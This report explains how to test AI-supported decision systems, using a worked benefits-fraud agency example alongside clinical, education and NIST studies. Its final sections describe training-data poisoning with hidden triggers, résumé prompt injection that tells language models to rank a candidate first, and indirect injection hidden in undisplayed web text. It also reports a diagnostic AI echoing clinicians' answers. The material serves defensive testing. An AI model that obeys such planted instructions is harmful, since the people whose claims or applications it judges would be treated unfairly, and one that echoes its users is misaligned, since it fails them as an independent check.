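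The analysis deliberately left out data quality and algorithm failures. This is a reasonable way to keep the work manageable, but it means the 22 scenarios can't cover every way a patient might come to harm.

Hazard analysis can also change the model itself. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for adults with sepsis. They used a different hazard-led method, AMLAS, and defined four dangerous situations, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to someone whose blood pressure is already high. They then retrained the model with a penalty for each dangerous decision.

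At about 984,000 recorded decision points, clinicians made one of the four kinds of dangerous decision 21,489 times. The original model would have done so 20,079 times and the retrained model 18,929 times, which is 12% less often than the clinicians.

These figures come from past records, and no patient received the recommended treatment. The decisions counted as hazardous were also probably not all dangerous. When blood pressure was low, clinicians gave little or no treatment 54% of the time, which met the definition of a hazard. Festor and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, some of the model's apparent advantage comes from how hazards were defined.

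### Improving the model or improving the review

Tracing the whole system also helps an agency decide what to improve. Suppose the benefits agency can afford one of two projects. The first raises the model's detection rate from 70% to 80% without adding false flags. The model flags 1,600 frauds instead of 1,400, and since caseworkers hold 90% of those, the agency stops 180 more. The second project halves the rate at which caseworkers hold honest flagged claims, from 40% to 20%, without letting more fraud through, so 720 fewer honest claimants have their claims held.

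| | Frauds stopped | Honest claims held | Break-even weight against the present practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported system as it is | 1,260 | 1,440 | 0.55 |
| With better detection | 1,440 | 1,440 | 0.76 |
| With better review | 1,260 | 720 | 3.83 |

If a wrongful hold has weight *w* relative to a stopped fraud, better review is worth more than better detection when 720*w* is greater than 180, or *w* is above 0.25. An official with a weight of exactly 0.25 would accept four wrongful holds for each fraud stopped, or five holds in all. The two officials in the previous section would accept only three and two holds in all, so both should choose better review.

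The last column compares each version with the agency's present practice, which stops 800 frauds and wrongly holds 600 honest claims. Better review makes the AI-supported system preferable even for someone who thinks one wrongful hold cancels out the benefit of stopping three frauds. Better detection changes the break-even weight much less.

An agency that cared mainly about fraud losses should still work on the model. Of the 740 fraudulent claims the agency pays, the model missed 600 and caseworkers released only 140. Even perfect caseworkers could stop only the 1,400 frauds that reach them. Halving the model's false flags would also spare 720 honest claimants and leave caseworkers with 1,800 fewer claims to read.

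Both projects are probably unrealistic. The usual way to detect more fraud is to lower the score at which the model flags a claim, which also adds false flags. If this added 1,800 false flags, caseworkers would wrongly hold another 720 honest claims at their current error rate. They would also have 7,000 claims to review instead of 5,000, so that error rate might not last.

Likewise, caseworkers who become more reluctant to hold claims will probably release some more fraud. If the share of flagged frauds they hold fell from 90% to 80%, the agency would stop 140 fewer frauds. Sparing 720 honest claimants would still be worth it to anyone who values sparing one honest claimant at more than about 0.19 times the value of stopping one fraud.

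The two parts can also affect each other. Caseworkers who hear that the model has improved may check its flags less carefully, a form of automation bias. If the share of honest flagged claims they hold rose from 40% to 45%, there would be 180 more wrongful holds, equal to the number of additional frauds stopped.

### When a harmful model still predicts well

In all these calculations, a claim is honest or fraudulent before the model assesses it, and holding the claim doesn't change that. A medical prediction, however, can affect the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient will die soon, doctors may withhold a treatment that would have kept the patient alive.

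A hospital may not notice this from the model's performance. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays the same or even improves.

Their example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it.

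To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. As in the original example, radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group, where 70 patients survive for six months with or without it. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive that long with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the usual measure of how well a model separates patients. It is the chance that, given a randomly chosen survivor and a randomly chosen patient who died, the model predicted better survival for the survivor, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For a model that sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who were in the group with the better prediction, and the share of deaths that were in the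 other group.

When everyone is treated, the slow group has 70 of the 110 survivors (63.6%) and the fast group has 60 of the 90 deaths (66.7%). The AUC is the average of these two percentages, about 0.65. After the change, the slow group has 70 of the 90 survivors and the fast group has 80 of the 110 deaths, so the AUC rises to about 0.75.

| | Treat everyone | Treat only slow tumours | Treat only fast tumours |
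|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Six-month survival, overall | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Patients exposed to side effects | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The new policy causes 20 patients to die within six months, yet the model appears to perform better than before. The last column shows the policy that the centre should have chosen. It exposes as few patients to side effects as the new policy does and shortens no one's life, but ranking the policies by AUC would place it below the new policy.

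The proof depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome, and a model that uses a single feature to divide patients into two groups. It also assumes that doctors treated everybody or nobody before the model was introduced, that they treat only one of the two groups afterwards, and that the mix of patients stays the same. In practice, doctors usually vary treatment between patients before any model is introduced, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to future work.

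If doctors give a treatment only to the patients with the best predicted survival, and the treatment never reduces survival in either group, the AUC can't fall. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

A model's AUC can also fall while patients' outcomes improve. Suppose a model sorts patients into two equal groups whose untreated risks of a heart attack are 30% and 10%. Doctors start treating the high-risk group and halve its risk to 15%. Heart attacks fall from 20% of all patients to 12.5%, but the AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

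So a change in AUC can mean benefit or harm. Under these assumptions, a hospital can tell which if it also knows whether doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

The second result concerns calibration, or how well predicted chances match actual frequencies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed the outcomes it predicts. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference to the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, a model trained on past records would predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Once these patients lose their treatment, only 20% survive, so the model is badly calibrated for them.

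Checking calibration would therefore have revealed the change in the radiotherapy case, but not whether it was good. If survival in the fast group had risen to 60%, the model's predictions would have been just as wrong.

A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can still be useful for treatment decisions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude otherwise, but their theorem covers only the predicted outcome, and a decision can have other effects that matter. If the cancer centre had treated only the fast-growing tumours, the model's predictions of 70% and 40% would have stayed correct, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

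When a benefits agency holds an honest person's claim, it can make that person look fraudulent in its records. Suppose 144 of the 1,440 honest claimants on hold fail to return a form in time, perhaps because they have had to move, and the agency records their claims as fraud. The share of holds it counts as correct then rises from 47% to 52%. If the agency trains its next model on those records, the model will learn to flag people like those 144 claimants.

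### When accurate predictions change nothing

Sometimes an institution wants its predictions to affect the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, gives the example of schools that estimate each student's chance of graduating so that they can help those at risk. A prediction that a student will drop out has served its purpose if the student graduates instead. The danger is that the prediction proves correct because nobody gave the student useful help.

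Wisconsin had a system of this kind, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. Every year, it gave each middle-school student in the state's public schools a predicted chance of graduating on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues; preprint 2023, conference paper 2025) studied the system's effects using records of about 215,000 students whose graduation results were known.

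The system ranked students well overall, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labeled high-risk. It was less good at comparing students from different groups. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White students got scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have helped White students before non-White students who were equally likely to graduate.

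The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to find out whether the labels helped anyone. Students got a high-risk label if their score, plus a small margin for error, was below 0.785. Students just below that cutoff are almost identical to those just above it, except for the label. If the label leads schools to give effective help, graduation rates should jump at the cutoff.

Perdomo and colleagues compared 1,888 students whose scores were within 0.01 of the threshold between risk labels, in districts that looked at the system at least once a year. A high-risk label rather than a moderate-risk one was associated with a 4.8 percentage point increase in on-time graduation (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimated increase for a moderate-risk label rather than a low-risk one was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

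These results don't show that the system failed, because they are compatible with an increase of 4.8 points as well as with no effect. An increase of that size would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The design covers only students near the line, so the effect on those with much lower scores could be larger or smaller. It also measures only the effect of the label, so it would miss the effect of any help that schools gave equally to students on both sides of the line.

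Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial of such systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. Its results were no more encouraging. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the systems had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

One possible explanation is that schools didn't know what to do with the labels or couldn't afford to do it. The state told schools to look at high-risk students first and offered training, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that it gave no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and collected no systematic data on what schools did. Without that data, it's impossible to tell whether the students got no additional help or got help that didn't work. In a typical year, about a third of districts didn't log on, so the predictions couldn't help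 their students.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual predictions at all. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district. Of the 11% of students the first model ranked at highest risk, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those the second model ranked at highest risk. If some form of help raised any student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, giving it to either group would produce the same number of additional graduates.

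That condition matters because the individual model has an advantage if help works best for the students in most trouble. Perdomo and colleagues found no evidence that the label's effect differed between groups, such as non-White students and those who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, but they could test this only for students near the cutoff. Ranking by school also overlooks struggling students in good schools. Still, it's cheap and easy to explain, and it points to help that individual scores would not suggest, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was finding help that works, not finding the students who needed it, though they warn against assuming that this applies in places very different from Wisconsin.

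The benefits agency could run into a similar limit if its investigators can complete only 2,000 cases a year. Caseworkers hold 2,700 claims, so 700 would still be waiting at the end of the first year, many of them honest. Better detection would add 180 holds and make the queue longer. Better review would reduce the holds to 1,980, which the investigators could complete within the year.

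## Testing people and the AI together

Before the system affects any claimant, the agency can estimate the share of flagged claims its caseworkers hold, which is 90% for fraudulent claims and 40% for honest ones. It can give caseworkers closed files with the model's flags, then compare their decisions with what investigators eventually found.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Over-reliance* means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. The clearest way to measure them is to record each person's answer before and after they see the advice.

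- The over-reliance rate covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person switches to the wrong answer.
- The under-reliance rate covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person still ends up wrong.

An overall agreement rate doesn't show how many of the held claims are fraudulent and how many are honest. The agency's caseworkers hold 2,700 of the 5,000 flagged claims, so they agree with 54% of flags. If they held the same number at random without opening a file, their agreement rate would be the same, but they would stop 756 frauds instead of 1,260 and hold 1,944 honest claims instead of 1,440.

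Even separate rates for over-reliance and under-reliance can mislead if they cover the wrong cases. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, some of whom saw suggestions from GPT-5 after giving a first answer. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, doctors corrected 85 of 178 answers, so the under-reliance rate was 52%. Only 1 of 69 initially right answers became wrong after bad advice. The true over-reliance rate is probably higher than the about 1.5% this implies, because the 69 appear to include answers on which the AI was also right, where there was no bad advice to follow.

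The rates also vary with the situation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of experienced quiz players who answered a question, saw answers from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. Overall, the teams missed only 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, but that figure rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer. An agency that adds a second model as a cross-check should test for this effect, because a model that agrees with a caseworker's mistake could make it harder to correct.

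*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors that automation bias can cause. People make an error of commission when they follow bad advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. The agency's process makes omissions certain, because no caseworker sees the 600 frauds that the model doesn't flag.

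### Whether people and AI together beat either alone

A person and an AI may not do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, examined this using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which supplied 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The review measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. People and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger when the task was to choose between fixed options, as a caseworker does (*g* = −0.27).

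The combination outperformed both people and the AI when people alone did better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI did better than people (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. For bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

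Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. Still, the two reviews used almost entirely different studies and reached similar results.

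Three recent experiments show how much the answer can vary.

| Experiment | People alone | Together | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second | 87% or 90% |
| Kidney diagnosis, 97 doctors | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Quiz questions, 23 players | 43% | 82% | 59% |

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the first row. The percentages are marks on a 19-point scale for diagnostic reasoning, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. The abstract gives the score for AI alone as 90%, but the results section gives 87%. Either way, the score came from only 30 answers and didn't differ significantly from the scores of clinicians using AI. The trial therefore shows that AI helped the clinicians, but not whether clinicians using AI did better than AI alone.

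In the kidney trial, the AI did much better alone than the doctors did with its help. The doctors ignored about half of the advice that could have corrected their mistakes.

The quiz teams beat both the players and the AI systems, and did slightly better than someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers (78%). But the question writers deliberately chose questions on which people and AI would have different strengths, and a benefits agency can't choose its claims that way.

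Many studies don't compare human-AI teams with the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 evaluations, found that 86% reported a benefit from human-AI teams compared with human-only practice. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* defends the human-only comparison, arguing that clinicians will be making the decisions anyway. That is reasonable if the law requires a human decision. But people can do better than they would unaided just by copying a more accurate AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why people should be involved at all in that case, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

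The agency should measure the performance of the model alone, the caseworkers alone, and the two together. Its caseworkers with the model do better than the model alone unless wrongful holds are given almost no weight, but the agency also needs to know how well they would do without the model.

A team can outperform both the reviewer alone and the model alone without making good decisions. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that this can happen when the reviewer and the model are both poor. A team's average can also improve while results get worse for some groups, or improve only slightly while taking reviewers a lot of time.

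### Designing a test for caseworkers

The agency should test the people who will use the system, including new recruits. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Bad advice reduced accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A test on only the very experienced radiologists would have shown a much smaller drop.

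The test needs files with known answers, such as old claims that investigators examined thoroughly. The model's real mistakes make better test cases than invented ones, which may be unusually easy or hard to spot. The share of honest claims should also be realistic. At the agency, 72% of flagged claims are honest. If only 10% of those in the test were honest, caseworkers would learn to trust flags far more than they should.

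To estimate the 40% rate to within five percentage points, the agency would need about 370 decisions on honest flagged claims (1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05²). The usual mix would also include about 144 fraudulent files, enough to estimate the 90% rate about as precisely. The formula assumes independent decisions, but one caseworker's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the agency would need more files, spread over many caseworkers.

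Synthetic files cost less and keep real people's records private. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiologists on realistic invented patients and recommends such simulations before hospitals use AI on real cases. However, its cases described scans in words, which is easier to arrange than having radiologists read the scans themselves but is a different task. Similarly, invented benefit claims might not reproduce the missing pages and contradictory dates that make real files difficult.

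Some caseworkers should judge the files without flags, so that the agency can tell whether the flag caused a caseworker to hold an honest claim. Of the others, some should see the flag before they read the file and some after they have written down a provisional decision.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, total scores did not differ significantly between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first and those who saw it later. For final diagnoses and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. But the AI in this trial was usually right, and seeing its opinion first could do more damage when it is wrong, so AI-first isn't necessarily the safer order.

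The AI was also influenced by the clinician's answer, despite instructions to analyse each case independently. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's suggestions included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If a language model at the agency could read a caseworker's notes, it might repeat the caseworker's suspicion instead of giving an independent second opinion.

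### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST tested people and AI together on a broader scale in a pilot reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025). Five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for something riskier.

| Scenario | What the application should do | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
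| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Protecting private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that suits a person's diet | Serving different groups of people equally well |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip using real places and routes | Avoiding confident false statements |

NIST tested at three levels. In *model testing*, a tester entered a fixed list of prompts, such as a request for a holiday barbecue recipe suitable for someone with coeliac disease. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people used it for their own everyday purposes, such as planning a trip. Trained annotators then assessed the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires.

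*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined the results. NIST converted every answer to a risk score from 0 to 10 and arranged the scores in a tree. Moving up the tree, it mostly averaged the scores until each of the three levels had a single score. The overall score was the worst of the three. The paper describes results for three applications, based on 19 field testers and 51 red teamers.

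| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV summaries | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Using the score from the worst level prevents good results in one kind of test from hiding bad results in another. But averaging within a level can still hide a problem. For example, the meal planner scored 7.42 for irrelevant information in field testing, but its average field-testing score was only 2.80.

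The meal planner looked worst in model testing and best in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but the pilot can't show which is right because its samples were small and its scores had no measure of uncertainty. NIST also warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task.

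The pilot's low stakes also limit what it can teach. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* that NIST uses substitutes for things it can't test directly, such as spoilers in place of real personal information. This makes testing easier, but someone who accidentally reads a spoiler loses very little. The questionnaire asked people how likely they were to cook a recommended meal, which measures an intention, not an outcome.

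ARIA's field testers were also using the applications for themselves, whereas a caseworker decides about somebody else, with other files waiting and a manager watching the results. The pilot is therefore more useful as a model for organising tests than as evidence about human review. NIST published a planning manual for similar evaluations in September 2026.

### When human review is a safeguard

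Workload is the most important condition for the agency to include in the test. Suppose the model stays the same, but a busy period leaves caseworkers so little time that they hold 80% of honest flagged claims instead of 40%. They still hold 90% of the fraudulent ones.

| | Usual workload | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| Honest claims held | 1,440 | 2,880 |
| Agreement with flags | 54% | 83% |
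| Net benefit at a weight of 0.5 | 540 | −180 |

The number of wrongful holds doubles. An official who gives a wrongful hold half the weight of a stopped fraud would prefer the AI-supported system at the usual workload, but would prefer no checking to hurried checking. The agreement rate also rises, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign that the model is working well.

Like Cockburn, critics of human oversight argue that a reviewer is a safeguard only with enough time, information, skill and authority. The evidence gives this some support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably help. The radiologists' results show that skill reduces the damage from bad advice but doesn't eliminate it.

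Authority isn't enough by itself either. In part of the quiz tournament, the AI systems could answer without permission, but teams could silence them. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing them than they would have by leaving them on. However, they did so at the best moment only 9% of the time and were too late 73% of the time, often after the AI had lost them points. The players also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, while a supervisor at the agency might wait months for an investigation to show that a flag was wrong.

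Defenders of human oversight reply that a well-designed workflow can give reviewers what they need. One example is the trial by Everett and colleagues, which used the same cases as an earlier trial in which access to an ordinary chatbot had made no significant difference to doctors' scores. The redesigned workflow compared the clinician's reasoning with the AI's and pointed out disagreements, and scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The redesign may not explain the whole gain, because only 8% of the clinicians were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

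Training may help too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors took a course on using AI. Afterwards, the doctors with AI assistance scored 71% and those without it scored 43%.

Another approach is to divide the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal by the medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar. AI would read the scans for which its confidence is high, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance did not improve performance on average because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

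His proposal depends on the AI's confidence being a reliable sign that it is right. In the quiz tournament, teams that changed their answer because of an AI's stated confidence were right only 52% of the time.

This evidence gives good reason to think that better workflows can help, but most of it concerns getting people to accept good advice. The agency needs caseworkers to reject bad flags, and to keep doing so when they are busy. Even in the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for final diagnoses and next steps fell in 12 cases after clinicians saw the AI's opinion, though they rose in 52. So the agency should test each condition on its own caseworkers.

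| Condition | What the agency could vary | What would count against the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes available for each file | Caseworkers hold more honest claims as time gets shorter |
| Information | Access to the records that would explain a flag | Caseworkers hold as many honest claims with the records as without them |
| Skill | Whether caseworkers see a flag at all | Without flags, they can't tell honest claims from fraudulent ones |
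| Authority | Whether a release needs a manager's approval | Caseworkers identify a mistaken flag but hold the claim anyway |

With those results, the agency could replace "a human reviews every flag" with a claim that evidence could disprove. For example, the agency might claim that caseworkers with 30 minutes per file and full access to payment records release at least 60% of honest flagged claims and hold at least 90% of fraudulent ones. It would need to repeat the test later, since caseworkers may lose skill as they get used to the AI. If caseworkers meet this standard with 30 minutes per file but not with 10, the agency has to hire more of them or flag fewer claims before the busy period starts.

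## Testing under attack, overload and degraded data

The agency tested its caseworkers on closed files with complete records, from claimants who weren't tailoring their claims to the model. But a recession can double the number of claims, an employer's records can stop updating, and fraudsters can work out what the model flags. The agency needs to know what would happen to claimants in each of these situations.

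### Turning worries into threat conditions

A *threat condition* is a specified adverse circumstance, hostile or accidental, under which the decision system must still perform acceptably. Organisations usually begin with worries that are too vague to test, such as "someone might hack the model" or "the data could be wrong". To turn such a worry into a threat condition, the organisation has to write down who or what causes the problem, what they can reach, what they know, how long the problem lasts and what outcome must still hold.

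| Condition | Cause and reach | Knowledge | Duration | Outcome that must still hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated input | A claimant alters an uploaded payslip | What the form asks for | One claim | At most 1 in 10 altered payslips leads to a payment |
| Poisoned data | A corrupt employee changes the recorded results of past investigations | Which records the next model will learn from | Until the agency retrains on clean records | No region's honest claimants face twice the usual rate of holds |
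| Hidden instructions | A claimant adds text aimed at a language model that summarises files | That the agency uses such a model | Until staff discover the trick | The text changes no decision |
| Gaming | Fraudsters compare which of their claims the agency held | The results of their own claims | Months | The agency stops at least as much fraud as under its present practice |
| Missing or stale data | A payroll feed stops updating | None | Two weeks | Nobody waits more than five extra days because of an old record |
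| Surge | Layoffs double the number of claims | None | Three months | Caseworkers still release at least 60% of honest flagged claims |
| Outage | The supplier's service fails | None | One day | Every payment due that day arrives by the next |
| Unannounced update | The supplier changes the model | None | Until staff notice | The agency wrongly holds fewer than 50 additional claims |

Half of these conditions involve no attacker, but a claimant whose payment stops misses the same rent whether the cause is an attack or an accident. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, likewise defines "AI corruption" to include accidents, such as fog that distorts a sensor's readings.

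The entries for reach and knowledge determine how hard the test is. The National Academies found that existing research on attacking AI assumed unimpeded access to the model, which ordinary security should prevent. They also thought that familiar weaknesses in software and networks often posed a greater threat than attacks specific to AI. However, an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another that the attacker can't access. The agency could run its tests twice, first giving the testers what any claimant can see and then what a dishonest employee can see.

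Poisoned data needs a different kind of test. An attacker can plant examples in the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and nobody can test every possible trigger. The National Academies suggest making the model fail on purpose and checking that the monitoring system detects it. This is a good test for attacks that degrade overall performance, but a trigger that clears only one gang's claims might affect too few cases to show up in any average.

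An update can be as disruptive as an attack. In Yorke's experiment, a new configuration could send reviewers far more referrals while barely changing accuracy. A supplier's update could cause a similar surge for the agency's caseworkers. The agency should therefore test some conditions together, especially because a fraudster who knows when caseworkers are busiest can apply then.

### When fraudsters learn what the model misses

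The model's 70% detection rate is an average over last year's frauds. Suppose 1,800 of these were of a common kind, such as undeclared jobs, and 200 were of a rarer kind, such as invented tenancies. If the model flags 75% of the common frauds and 25% of the rare ones, it flags 1,350 and 50, or 1,400 of the 2,000.

Fraudsters then notice which claims the agency pays. The following year they submit 200 of the first kind and 1,800 of the second. The model still detects 75% of the first kind and 25% of the second, so it flags 150 and 450 claims. That is 600 of the 2,000, which means its overall detection rate has fallen to 30%.

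An average failure rate predicts future failures only if future cases resemble the test cases, and here the fraudsters choose which kind of fraud to attempt. The agency would have learned more from the detection rate for each kind. The lowest rate, 25%, is what it would get if every fraudster switched to that kind of fraud, although a new kind could be even harder to detect.

The agency still reviews 5,000 flagged claims because it has hired enough caseworkers to review that many. Fewer of the highest-scoring claims are now fraudulent, so more of the 5,000 are honest. The caseworkers' error rates stay the same.

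| | Before | After fraudsters adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 1,400 | 600 |
| Honest claims flagged | 3,600 | 4,400 |
| Frauds stopped | 1,260 | 540 |
| Honest claims held | 1,440 | 1,760 |
| Model's accuracy | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Net benefit at a weight of 0.5 | 540 | −340 |

The agency stops 57% less fraud and wrongly holds 22% more honest claims, while the model's accuracy falls by only 1.6 percentage points. Its old process did better on both measures, stopping 800 frauds and wrongly holding 600 honest claims, so the AI-supported system is worse however the agency weights the two. That comparison may be unfair because fraudsters could have learned to evade the old process too, so the agency should test the old process under the same threat condition.

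The quota accounts for all 320 additional wrongful holds. If the agency had kept a fixed cut-off score instead, and honest claimants' scores had not changed, the model would have flagged only 4,200 claims and caseworkers would have wrongly held 1,440, as before. The drop of 800 flags would also have been a warning. With a quota, the number of flags never changes, so managers who see fewer confirmed frauds might conclude that fraud is falling. A random check of 1,000 unflagged claims would show otherwise, because it would find about 15 frauds instead of about 6.

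A quota also makes claimants compete to avoid being flagged, because lowering one claimant's score pushes somebody else into the top 5,000. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, studied similar competition among job applicants. They had two language models rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. Some résumés included an added sentence that offered no new qualifications but praised the candidate or told the model to rank them first.

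When all ten candidates had five years' experience and only one résumé contained the instruction, that candidate rose by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. The advantage shrank as more candidates used the instruction, and with DeepSeek it nearly disappeared once about 80% did. When half the candidates had ten years' experience, a candidate with five years who used the instruction rose by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek, sometimes past better-qualified candidates.

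Baxi and colleagues conclude that tests should include many attackers at once, because testing with one attacker can give a badly wrong estimate of how vulnerable a system is. Adding attackers would probably have a different effect at the agency. When job applicants all use the same trick, their advantages cancel out, but honest claimants have no reason to disguise their claims. Each additional fraudster who evades the model would therefore push another honest claim into review.

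The hiring experiment measured only rankings, and it used short résumés that differed mainly in years of experience. It didn't include a recruiter, who might have noticed the added sentence.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model reads the agency's instructions and a claimant's documents as one stream of text, and can wrongly treat part of a document as an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called *prompt injection*. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes direct injection, in which the user's own prompt changes the model's behaviour, from indirect injection. In an indirect attack, the instruction is in material the model retrieves or receives, such as a web page or an uploaded letter.

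Decision systems are especially exposed to indirect attacks because the people with the most to gain often write the documents these systems read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes this point about grant applications, and it also applies to benefit claims. People already put instructions to AI systems in web pages. Khodayari and Acharya's survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), found some aimed at customer-support agents and hiring systems. About 70% of the instructions it found were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, so a human reader wouldn't see them.

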